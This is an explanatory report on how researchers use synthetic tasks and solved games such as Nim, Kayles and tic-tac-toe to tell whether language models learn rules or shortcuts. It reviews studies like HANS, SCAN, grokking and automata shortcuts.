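# Using synthetic games to test whether language models learn rules rather than shortcuts

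## What is the difference between learning a rule and learning a shortcut?

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next piece of a text. When it answers a question correctly, it may have learned the rule that makes the answer correct, or it may have learned a shortcut, a simpler pattern that happens to give the same answer on the training examples. The model's answers can show which one it learned only on inputs where the rule and the shortcut give different answers. Such inputs are hard to find in ordinary text, and the answers to them are hard to mark. Synthetic games and puzzles can avoid both problems, because researchers write the data themselves and can compute the right answer to every question.

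In one task small enough to write out in full, the input is two whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the correct answer is whether their sum is "10 or more" or "less than 10". One procedure adds the numbers and compares the total with 10. Another ignores the second number and answers "10 or more" whenever the first is at least 5.

| Input | Sum | Answer from adding | Answer from the first number alone |
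|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 13 | 10 or more | 10 or more |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | less than 10 | less than 10 |
| 6 and 2 | 8 | less than 10 | 10 or more |
| 4 and 9 | 13 | 10 or more | less than 10 |

The two procedures agree on 75 of the 100 possible pairs. If a training set contains only pairs from those 75, a model that adds and a model that checks the first number will both get a perfect score on it, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish them.

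In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 2,000 examples of this task, of which 70% followed the first-number shortcut and 30% followed the sum. With standard training, the network scored 77.6% on what the paper calls clean accuracy, and 3.2% on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The training examples heavily favoured the shortcut, so the result is better as an illustration of the problem than as evidence of how often it occurs.

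### The terms

A *rule* is a procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input of the task, including inputs unlike the training data. A *shortcut* is a simpler procedure that agrees with the rule on most or all of the training data but fails elsewhere. It works by reading a *cue*, a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the rule. In the example the cue is whether the first number reaches 5. (The first number matters to the sum, of course, but the threshold of 5 has no place in addition.)

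The *training distribution* is the set of possible inputs together with the probability that each one appears in the training data. *Held-out data* are examples that researchers keep out of training and use for testing. Held-out data that come from the training distribution form a *random held-out set*. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distributions that the training and test examples come from.

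These definitions fix what a shortcut will score. Write r(x) for the rule's answer to input x and s(x) for the shortcut's. On test inputs from a distribution D, the shortcut's accuracy is the probability that the two agree:

A(D) = Pr[s(x) = r(x)], with x drawn from D.

In the example, A is 1 on the filtered training data, 0.75 on all 100 pairs, and 0 on a test made up only of the 25 pairs where the rule and the shortcut give different answers. A test made up only of such pairs is a *conflict test*. A distribution shift by itself does not guarantee any conflict. Testing only on pairs that begin with 9 is a large shift, but the shortcut still scores 90% because it gets only one of the ten pairs wrong, 9 and 0.

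### Why training does not prefer the rule

Developers usually build a language model in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the network receives a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, those examples come with correct answers.

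This calculation does not take into account how the network arrived at its probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that the token-level loss does not distinguish examples that promote inference from examples on which a surface pattern is enough. Once a model has learned a shortcut, it may therefore have little left to gain from learning the rule. Suppose that the two answers in the sums task are equally common, and that the first-number shortcut is right on 98% of the training examples. A model that guesses blindly has an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while a model that follows the shortcut with 98% confidence has an average loss of about 0.10. The shortcut provides about 86% of the possible reduction in loss, so learning to add can provide only the remaining 14% or so.

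A network that has learned the shortcut can still improve on the 2% of cases where the shortcut fails, and with enough training it may. But it can do so by memorising those exceptions one at a time instead of learning the rule.

### Where the concern comes from

The worry that a model has learned a shortcut instead of a rule has several names, including "right for the wrong reasons" and "the Clever Hans effect", both of which appear in the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

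*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is the classic demonstration of shortcut learning in language models. It examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). McCoy and colleagues suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words but means that the judge paid the actor. They also examined two narrower versions of the shortcut. One assumes that the premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and the other assumes that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it.

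MNLI, the standard training set at the time, favored these heuristics. Among its 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported the word-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it. The heuristic was therefore right on 89% of the pairs it applied to, and only about one in 1,500 training examples contradicted it.

To see what models had learned, they generated a test set, HANS, from sentence templates. It has 10,000 pairs for each of the three heuristics, half where the heuristic gives the right answer and half where it does not. The strongest model they tried was BERT, which its developers had pretrained on a large corpus, mainly by having it fill in hidden words. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on pairs where the heuristics were right, but only 16%, 4% and 16% on pairs where they were wrong.

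Random guessing would get 50% of those items right, and a model that was merely confused by unfamiliar sentences would score near that. To score 4%, a model has to consistently follow a procedure that gives the wrong answer.

The evidence suggests that the test was fair and within the network's capacity. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. Three linguists new to the project scored 97%. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of item (75% and 77%), so their mistakes did not follow the heuristics. BERT could also learn the distinctions from suitable training data. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples, its scores on HANS rose to 100% in every category.

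The extra training did not necessarily teach BERT the rules of inference. In a further run, the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It transferred well to some of them, but its accuracy on passive sentences with the answer "entailment" fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The added data still included many passives with the opposite answer, and McCoy and colleagues think BERT may have learned a new shortcut, treating every passive premise as non-entailment.

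The original result has held up. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a conventionally trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap misleads, though with a spread of almost 10 points around the second figure. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, although that is the correct answer for only half of them. BERT is very small by 2026 standards, and its scores don't show how current large models behave. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested larger models of its day on inference and found that a few worked examples in the prompt did not remove the problem.

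In the general definition from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a shortcut is a decision procedure that fits the training data and succeeds on a random held-out set, but fails when the test distribution changes. The "intended solution" meets the first two conditions and still succeeds after the change.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could fit this data in at least three ways: by recognising the shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or checking the location. A simple three-layer network learned the location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere. Geirhos and colleagues add that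 a convolutional network, which applies the same filter across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut. Which shortcut a model learns therefore depends on the network as well as the data. They also doubt that scale solves the problem, because large real-world datasets usually contain systematic biases too.

### Why ordinary text does not settle the question

The stars and moons are an easy case because everyone agrees what the right procedure is. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people use machine learning on them. In natural language inference, even the right label can be unclear. MNLI distinguishes hypotheses that contradict the premise from hypotheses that the premise leaves open, but McCoy and colleagues merged the two labels in HANS because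 they often could not tell which applied. For example, if the actor was helped by the judge, the actor may also have helped the judge. When a model's answer differs from the label on an item like that, the label may be wrong.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, observes that training corpora are so vast and opaque that we can rarely rule out that they contain a similar example. A model that correctly answers an apparently new problem might therefore be applying the rule or recalling a similar problem from its training data.

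Developers try to remove test questions from training data, usually by searching for overlapping wording, but this can miss questions that have been reworded. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the entire post-training dataset of Olmo 3, a language model, for reworded benchmark questions, and then fine-tuned models on such rewordings. Scores rose even on benchmark questions that had no reworded version in the fine-tuning data, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the gain could match the gain from exact copies. This makes it hard to infer rule learning from a benchmark, because a model that had learned the rule would also improve on unseen questions.

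In a game such as Nim, the best move can be calculated, so there is no dispute over the right answer. Researchers who generate the training data can also check what is in it, and can even plant a shortcut there.

### A matter of degree

Whether a procedure counts as a rule or a shortcut can depend on which inputs are valid. In the sums example, suppose the first-number shortcut is given exceptions, so that it answers "10 or more" for 4 and 9, "less than 10" for 6 and 2, and so on. With 25 exceptions, it is right on all 100 pairs. If the valid inputs stop at 9, this procedure meets the definition of a rule, however ugly it is. If larger numbers are also valid, it is still a shortcut, because it wrongly answers "less than 10" for 3 and 48.

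Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four pretrained language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". In their main model, about 200 neurons (single units of the network) per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the behaviour. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every answer in that range. The correct answer becomes the most probable because many such neurons each raise its probability a little, though none of them does the subtraction.

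Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to some heuristic type. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the prompts it applied to by 29 points on average, from 95%. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a true algorithm and memorisation. The heuristics cover most of the task, but on the prompts the main model gets wrong, they gave the correct answer less support on average. People drew up the list of heuristic types, so the analysis would not identify heuristics that no one thought to look for. The models also treat a number like 226 as a single token, which rules out the digit-by-digit method that children learn. The researchers acknowledge that models which split numbers into digits might work differently.

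Tests on grammar give similar results. German articles are among the most rule-like parts of language, since they follow a small, closed table of gender and case. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) adjusted models to change the article in one cell of that table and measured the effect on the other cells. The changes spread, but only partly in the pattern the grammar predicts. The paper concludes that something like memorisation plays an important part, but acknowledges that its method could miss a rule implemented across much of the network.

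If models hold partial procedures of this sort, "did it learn the rule?" will often have no clear yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to ask which inputs the model fails on. Two models could each score 75% on the hundred sums, one by checking the first number and the other by adding with random slips. You could tell them apart by their errors, because the first model would fail on the same 25 pairs every time. BERT's errors on HANS also followed a pattern. It was right on 39% of the misleading items built on a conjunction ("the actor and the doctor saw the artist, so the actor saw the doctor") and on none of those that swapped subject and object.

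## Why test with a game whose best move is known?

Researchers can use a model's errors to tell whether it learned a rule or a shortcut only if they know the right answer to every question and the answer each suspected shortcut would produce. They can calculate both in Nim.

### Nim with one pile

In single-pile Nim, two players take turns removing between 1 and m objects from a pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. A position is *won* if the player to move can force a win, and *lost* if the opponent can.

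The winning strategy is to leave your opponent a multiple of m + 1 objects. Suppose you face such a multiple and take k objects. Your opponent can then take m + 1 − k, which is also between 1 and m, and you face a multiple of m + 1 again. This repeats until your opponent takes the last object, so every multiple of m + 1 is a losing position for the player to move.

The player to move can win from any pile whose size n is not a multiple of m + 1. Dividing n by m + 1 then leaves a remainder, or *residue*, n mod (m + 1), which is between 1 and m. Taking that many objects leaves a multiple of m + 1. No other move wins, because any other legal number leaves a pile that is not a multiple, and the opponent can then use the same strategy.

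With 45 objects and a limit of 7, you win by leaving a multiple of 8 after each turn. Since 45 = 5 × 8 + 5, the winning move is to take 5, leaving 40. If your opponent takes 3, leaving 37, you take 5 again and leave 32. Your later turns leave 24, 16, 8 and 0.

In the *misère* version, whoever takes the last object loses, and the strategy is to leave one more than a multiple of 8. From 45, you take 4 and leave 41. This rule change alters the right answer for every pile, so a model that had stored the answers to the ordinary game would get the misère version wrong.

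### Nim with several piles

Bouton named Nim and solved the version with several piles in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901). Each turn, a player takes any number of objects from one pile. Whoever takes the last object on the table wins.

Bouton's rule uses binary notation, in which the columns stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Write the pile sizes under one another in binary. Under each column, write 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The resulting binary number is the *nim-sum*, which programmers call the bitwise exclusive-or. The player to move has lost if the nim-sum is 0, and can win otherwise. For piles of 3, 4 and 5, the nim-sum is 2:

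| | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pile of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pile of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the 2s column has an odd number of 1s, and only the pile of 3 has a 1 in that column. Taking 2 from that pile leaves 1, 4 and 5, whose nim-sum is 0.

The proof resembles the one for a single pile. If the nim-sum is 0, any move makes it nonzero, because changing one pile's size changes at least one of its binary digits and makes that column odd. If the nim-sum is not 0, a player can make it 0 by choosing a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column, changing that 1 to 0, and setting the digits to its right so that every column is even. The new number is smaller than the old one whatever the digits on the right, so the player can reach it by removing objects. A player who once leaves a nim-sum of 0 can therefore do so on every later turn, including the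 last.

### Other games with the same theory

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaNIM Arena, a benchmark built from Nim and four related games. All five are *impartial games*, meaning that both players see the whole position, the legal moves depend only on the position and not on whose turn it is, and play always ends. Chess is not impartial, because one player can move only the white pieces.

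Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy separately proved in the 1930s that, when the last player to move wins, every position in an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim pile from which a player may take any number of objects. The size of that pile is the position's *Grundy number*. A finished position has Grundy number 0. For any other position, it is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of a position reachable in one move.

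A position is lost exactly when its Grundy number is 0, so the winning strategy is to move to a position with Grundy number 0. In single-pile Nim with a limit of m, the Grundy number of n objects is the residue n mod (m + 1). The Grundy number of a position made of separate parts is the nim-sum of the parts' Grundy numbers.

Kayles shows how much work this saves. Players take turns knocking down one pin or two adjacent pins in a row, which may split the row in two. One pin has Grundy number 1, and two pins have Grundy number 2. From three pins, a player can leave two pins (2), one pin (1), or two separated pins (the nim-sum of 1 and 1, which is 0). The smallest number missing from these is 3, so a row of three has Grundy number 3. By the same method, a row of four has Grundy number 1. A position with a row of four and a separate single pin therefore has nim-sum 0, so the player to move is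 in a losing position. Without the theorem, you would need to analyse every combination of rows as a new game.

The theorem provides a method of calculation for every impartial game, but not always a short formula. The four games that Oh and colleagues added to Nim differ in this respect:

| Game | How to play | What is known about winning |
|---|---|---|
| Kayles | Knock down one pin or two adjacent pins; the last player to move wins | Grundy numbers come from the step-by-step calculation, and repeat every 12 pins beyond 70 |
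| Fibonacci Nim | Take from one pile, but not all of it on the first move; after that, take at most twice what the opponent just took; the last player to move wins | The first player loses if the pile is a Fibonacci number (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...); otherwise, write the pile as a sum of non-neighbouring Fibonacci numbers and take the smallest, so from 20 = 13 + 5 + 2 take 2 |
| Chomp | Choose a square on a grid of chocolate and remove it along with everything above it and to its right; whoever takes the poisoned corner loses | The first player can always win, but no general formula gives the move |
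| Corner Queen | Move a chess queen left, down or diagonally towards a corner; whoever reaches the corner wins | A formula based on the golden ratio gives the lost positions |

In Chomp, on any grid larger than one square, a short argument proves that the first player has a winning opening move, but doesn't identify it. Suppose the first player removes only the square farthest from the poison. Either this move wins or the second player has a winning reply. Any such reply would also have removed the far square, so the first player could have opened with it instead. On small grids, a computer can find a winning opening move by search.

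### What an exact answer makes possible

Once the strategy is known, a program can generate as many questions with correct answers as an experiment requires by drawing pile sizes at random and computing each residue. With pile sizes up to a million, researchers can set some aside for testing and confirm that none of them appears in the training data.

Researchers can also test a model on larger numbers than it was trained on. *NIM/AI challenges* (Friedman, 2017) includes a similar suggestion from the machine-learning researcher John Schulman, who thought that a network that generalised from small games of Nim to larger ones had probably found the correct rule. Schulman also warned that this kind of generalisation was still unsolved for ordinary arithmetic, and that having two players would make it harder. Asking for a single move in single-pile Nim avoids the second difficulty, because finding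 the best move is then just a division problem.

The choice of m changes how hard that division is. When m is 9, the winning move is the last digit of the pile size, and a model can copy it without calculating anything. When m is 7, the winning move depends on the last three digits, because 1,000 is a multiple of 8. When m is 6, every digit matters. A larger m doesn't necessarily make the division harder, and a test with m = 9 would be very weak evidence of whether a model can divide.

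Researchers can also work out in advance what a model would score with only part of the rule. Suppose that m is 7, the test contains only won positions, and all seven answers are equally common. A model that narrows the answer to several candidates and guesses evenly among them would score as follows:

| What the model works out | Candidates for a pile of 45 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 14% |
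| Whether the pile is odd or even | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 29% |
| The residue after division by 4 | 1, 5 | 57% |
| The residue after division by 8 | 5 | 100% |

The two middle rows are *coarse heuristics*, partial versions of the rule that leave a few candidates. A model's wrong answers would show whether it used one of them. For example, a model that had learned only the residue after division by 4 would confuse 5 with 1 but never with 2. A score of 57% alone would not prove that a model used a coarse heuristic, because it might have learned the full rule but apply it unreliably.

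A solved game is also useful for testing methods intended for unsolved ones. *p-adic Manifold Learning and Benchmark Tasks from Impartial Games* (Mihara, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a game's lost positions from a small sample. Mihara eventually aims to apply the method to complicated impartial games, but uses three-pile Nim as the benchmark because its lost positions are already known.

### Checking every position

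If a game is small enough, researchers can test every position instead of a sample. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) tested a network on all 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 positions of Nim with three piles of 0 to 7 objects. The network was not trained. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, worked from the rules to choose all 4,323 of the network's weights so that it would compute the nim-sum and score each of 24 possible moves.

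Of the 512 positions, 448 are won, 63 are lost, and one is the empty table. Garrido Merchán started the network from each won position, followed every possible sequence of replies by the opponent, and found that the network never lost. A separate program, which worked backwards from the end of the game, gave the same results as the nim-sum rule on all 512 positions.

Garrido Merchán also tried Wythoff's game, which is Corner Queen played with two piles. On each turn, a player takes any number of objects from one pile or the same number from both. Apart from the empty table, the lost positions are the pairs (⌊kφ⌋, ⌊kφ²⌋) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618) and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The first three pairs are (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7).

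With piles of 0 to 7, Wythoff's game has only 64 positions, and the network again played perfectly. But it needed 57 stored entries, one for each won position, while the Nim network needed none. Garrido Merchán explains this by the fact that φ is irrational, so no fixed-size network of this kind can compute the formula exactly for every k. The count of 57 comes from one design, and another might need fewer entries.

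Both networks pass a complete check, although one calculates and the other mostly looks up answers. We know how they differ only because their weights were chosen openly. If a trained network played all 64 positions perfectly, we could not tell from that result whether it had learned the formula or a table. We could find out by testing it on larger piles, because a table that stops at 7 has no entry for a pile of 8.

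### Traps in the design

Lost positions have no winning move to use as the correct answer. In single-pile Nim with a limit of 7, one pile size in eight is lost. If the program that writes the training data labels all of these "take 1", the model learns a convention that has nothing to do with winning. Researchers can leave lost positions out, add an answer that means "no winning move", or accept any legal move, as Garrido Merchán did. The choice affects the chance level, because the extra answer makes eight options instead of seven.

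If a test asks only whether a position is won, a model can score 87.5% on the 512-position version of Nim by answering "won" every time.

Some positions also have more than one winning move. The nim-sum of 5, 6 and 7 is 4, and all three piles have a 1 in the 4s column, so taking 4 from any of them wins. Oh and colleagues say each position in their fixed dataset has a unique optimal move. Won positions in single-pile Nim always do, but in Kayles a player facing a row of six can win by taking the middle two pins, the second pin, or the fifth. A test that stores one answer per position would mark two of these moves wrong. It is safer to accept any move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.

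That solves the problem for marking but not for supervised fine-tuning, which needs a particular answer to train on. If the program always picks the leftmost winning pile, the model may learn to prefer piles on the left.

A test can also use only positions with one winning move. Riis (2026), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, describes a family of these with one pile of 2 and any number of piles of 1. The winning move is to take 2 from the larger pile if the number of piles of 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. The rule is easy to state, but Riis uses these positions to study why networks might struggle to learn it.

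Tests based on whole games can hide mistakes that tests on single positions would reveal. Riis distinguishes strong mastery, the ability to find a winning move in every won position, from weak mastery, the ability to win from a particular start. Suppose a game starts with two equal piles and the model moves second. It can win every time by copying its opponent's move in the other pile, without ever computing a nim-sum, but this shortcut wouldn't help with piles of 3, 4 and 5. A whole-game test can also miss a bad move if the opponent replies with another. This may happen in MetaNIM Arena's simulator, where models play against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

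Large pretrained models are also harder to test with Nim because the game is famous. Bouton's solution has been in print since 1901, so a model that plays well may be recalling the strategy rather than working it out. When Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4o on single positions, it chose the best move 95% of the time in Nim, but only 33% in Fibonacci Nim and 19% in Kayles. The model may have done better at Nim because the game was more familiar, or because their version was easier, requiring only division by 4. They also tested only 11 to 20 positions per game. Researchers can prevent recall of the published strategy by training a network from scratch, or make it less likely by disguising the game.

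### Games without a formula

Many games have an exactly known best move but no formula for it. In tic-tac-toe, a program can work backwards from the finished boards, one move at a time, to find the result of every position back to the empty grid. Garrido Merchán counts 4,520 unfinished positions. The network for this game follows a list of priorities, such as completing a line or blocking the opponent, and stores 80 exceptions where the list would give the wrong move.

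The same backward search works on much larger games, including some chess endings. The ending with a king and rook against a lone king has 175,168 legal positions with the stronger side to move, and that side can always force checkmate within 16 moves. Checkers is solved too, but Garrido Merchán notes that its solution fills a 237-gigabyte database.

Researchers can mark answers in these games as reliably as in Nim, but it is harder to say what the model should have learned. Nim has a short procedure that works for piles of any size. Tic-tac-toe has a fixed board, so a complete table of its 4,520 positions would give the right answer on every valid input and count as a rule under the definition used here. A tic-tac-toe test can still measure how well a model handles positions missing from its training data, but it cannot go on to larger inputs, as a Nim test can with larger piles.

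No one can compute the best move with certainty for most positions in a full game of chess. Researchers instead use chess engines, programs that play far better than any human but can still be wrong. Legal moves are easier to check, because a simple program can list them for any position. Researchers can therefore test exactly whether a model has learned how the pieces move, but their judgment of whether it plays well depends on the engine.

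## What did earlier synthetic tasks show about reasoning in language models?

Nim is one of many tasks for which researchers can generate the data and compute every answer. The best-known experiments on such tasks used made-up commands, arithmetic and puzzles, and most date from 2017 to 2023. The networks they tested were very small or are now out of date, so their scores are little evidence of what current models can do. The experiments are more useful for showing how a network can pass one test of a rule and fail another.

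### New combinations of familiar words

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. A small grammar generates all the commands from 13 words, so anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can work out "jump twice".

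They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and dominated machine translation before transformers. They tried 180 variants in each experiment so that they wouldn't mistake a bad choice of network for a problem with the task. The results depended heavily on how they divided the commands between training and testing. One division was random, and the others were *designed splits*, in which the test set differs from the training data in a stated way.

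| Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The random split was easy even with little data. One of the best networks scored about 93% after training on 4% of the commands.

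A network that had learned a rule for "twice" would apply it to "jump" as readily as to "turn left". Lake and Baroni explain the difference by noting that the action LTURN appeared in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", which gave the network many examples of how to use it. JUMP appeared only in the translation of "jump" by itself. Inside the network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while the representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command.

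Even the network's success with "turn left" was oddly inconsistent. In a typical run, it correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

The "jump" test may be unfair, because nothing in the training data indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. To check this, Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 added and 88.4% with 32. The network could therefore learn to use the word, but it improved gradually, whereas a learner with the rule should need very few examples.

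*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. A follow-up by Lake and Baroni's group, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), used new splits that only rearranged familiar words, and its results supported the original conclusion. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation than the first study had, but that the group still concluded that the models do not learn compositionally, that is, by learning rules for combining known parts. The 2019 paper also reports that convolutional networks later did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but that their errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

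### A rule found in the weights

SCAN scores could show that a network lacked a rule, but not how a successful network produced its answers. Researchers worked this out for networks trained on modular arithmetic by examining their weights.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations like this one. Each number was a separate symbol, so the networks had no digits and no information about the numbers' order.

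In Power and colleagues' main example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It was nearly perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but it barely generalised to the other half before about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become accurate there. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*. The delay grew quickly as they removed data. On one table, when the training set was close to the minimum needed, removing another 1% of the data added 40% to 50% to the median time to generalise. On a more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

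Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned when trained to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through this data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The method is easiest to picture as a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add b to a, start at mark a and turn the hand b marks further. Going past the top takes care of the remainder automatically. The network uses five such dials at once. On these, adding 1 moves the hand not by one mark but by k marks, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Writing w for the angle 2πk/113, the network does the following on each dial:

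1. It converts a into the position of the hand, which it stores as the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two positions into the position for the sum, using the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each of the 113 possible answers c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). If c is correct, then a + b − c is 0 or 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1. For every other c, it is less than 1.
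4. It adds up the results from the five dials and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total.

One dial would be enough in principle, but wrong answers could score almost as high as the correct one. On the dial with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn. The same answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42 on the other four dials. If all five dials count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the correct answer's total is 5.

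Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies. When they kept only those five, it fell by 70%. This shows that the network relied on the five frequencies to perform the task, and that the rest of its output made its performance slightly worse.

This is unusually strong evidence that a network learned a rule. Its high accuracy on unseen pairs showed that it hadn't just memorized the training examples, but not which procedure it used instead. Researchers also couldn't test it on larger numbers, because the network has symbols only for 0 to 112.

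Nanda and colleagues also measured, at earlier stages of training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did on its training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the mechanism that uses the five frequencies, although its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance then improved suddenly as the network lost its memorised answers. They attribute this to weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so penalises solutions that need larger weights. If you had tested the network on unseen pairs at pass 9,000, you would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though most of the rule was already in place.

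Later work showed that a late jump in accuracy is not, on its own, a sign that a network has discovered an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. The method of Nanda and colleagues is also hard to extend. Researchers usually derive measures like theirs from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so they have to understand the final mechanism first (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort for one small network and one task.

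### Fewer steps than the problem seems to need

Modular addition applies one operation to two inputs. Many problems need a long chain of operations, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to carry them out.

A *finite automaton* is a simple model of such a chain. It has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. A light switch is an automaton with two states, on and off, and two inputs, "toggle" and "do nothing". To find out whether the light is on after 100 inputs, you could follow the switch through all 100 steps.

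*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can get the answer with far fewer layers. For the switch, it can count all the toggles at once and check whether the total is odd. A more general method works for every finite automaton. It treats each input as an instruction that covers every possible state, such as "on becomes off and off becomes on". It then merges neighbouring instructions into instructions for two steps, merges those into instructions for four, and so on, so a hundred inputs need only seven rounds of merging. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of automata, a fixed number of layers is enough, however long the input.

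They call these methods "shortcuts", meaning computations whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input, not superficial patterns that fail on unusual inputs. A shortcut in their sense can be exact, and then it is a rule as this report uses the word.

To test whether training finds an exact version, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they could not have reached this score by memorising.

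The same networks did much worse when the inputs changed. In the training data for the light switch, each input was a toggle with probability one half, so all but about 2 in 1,000 sequences contained between 35 and 65 toggles. Accuracy fell as Liu and colleagues moved that probability away from one half, and it was lower on totals that were rare in training. This is consistent with a network that counts the toggles correctly but has learned separately for each total whether it is odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. They conclude that a partly learned shortcut in their sense can also be a shortcut in the ordinary sense.

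Recurrent networks, which update a state after every input, avoided this weakness and kept perfect accuracy on these tests. So did transformers that wrote down the state after each step and gave more attention to recent positions.

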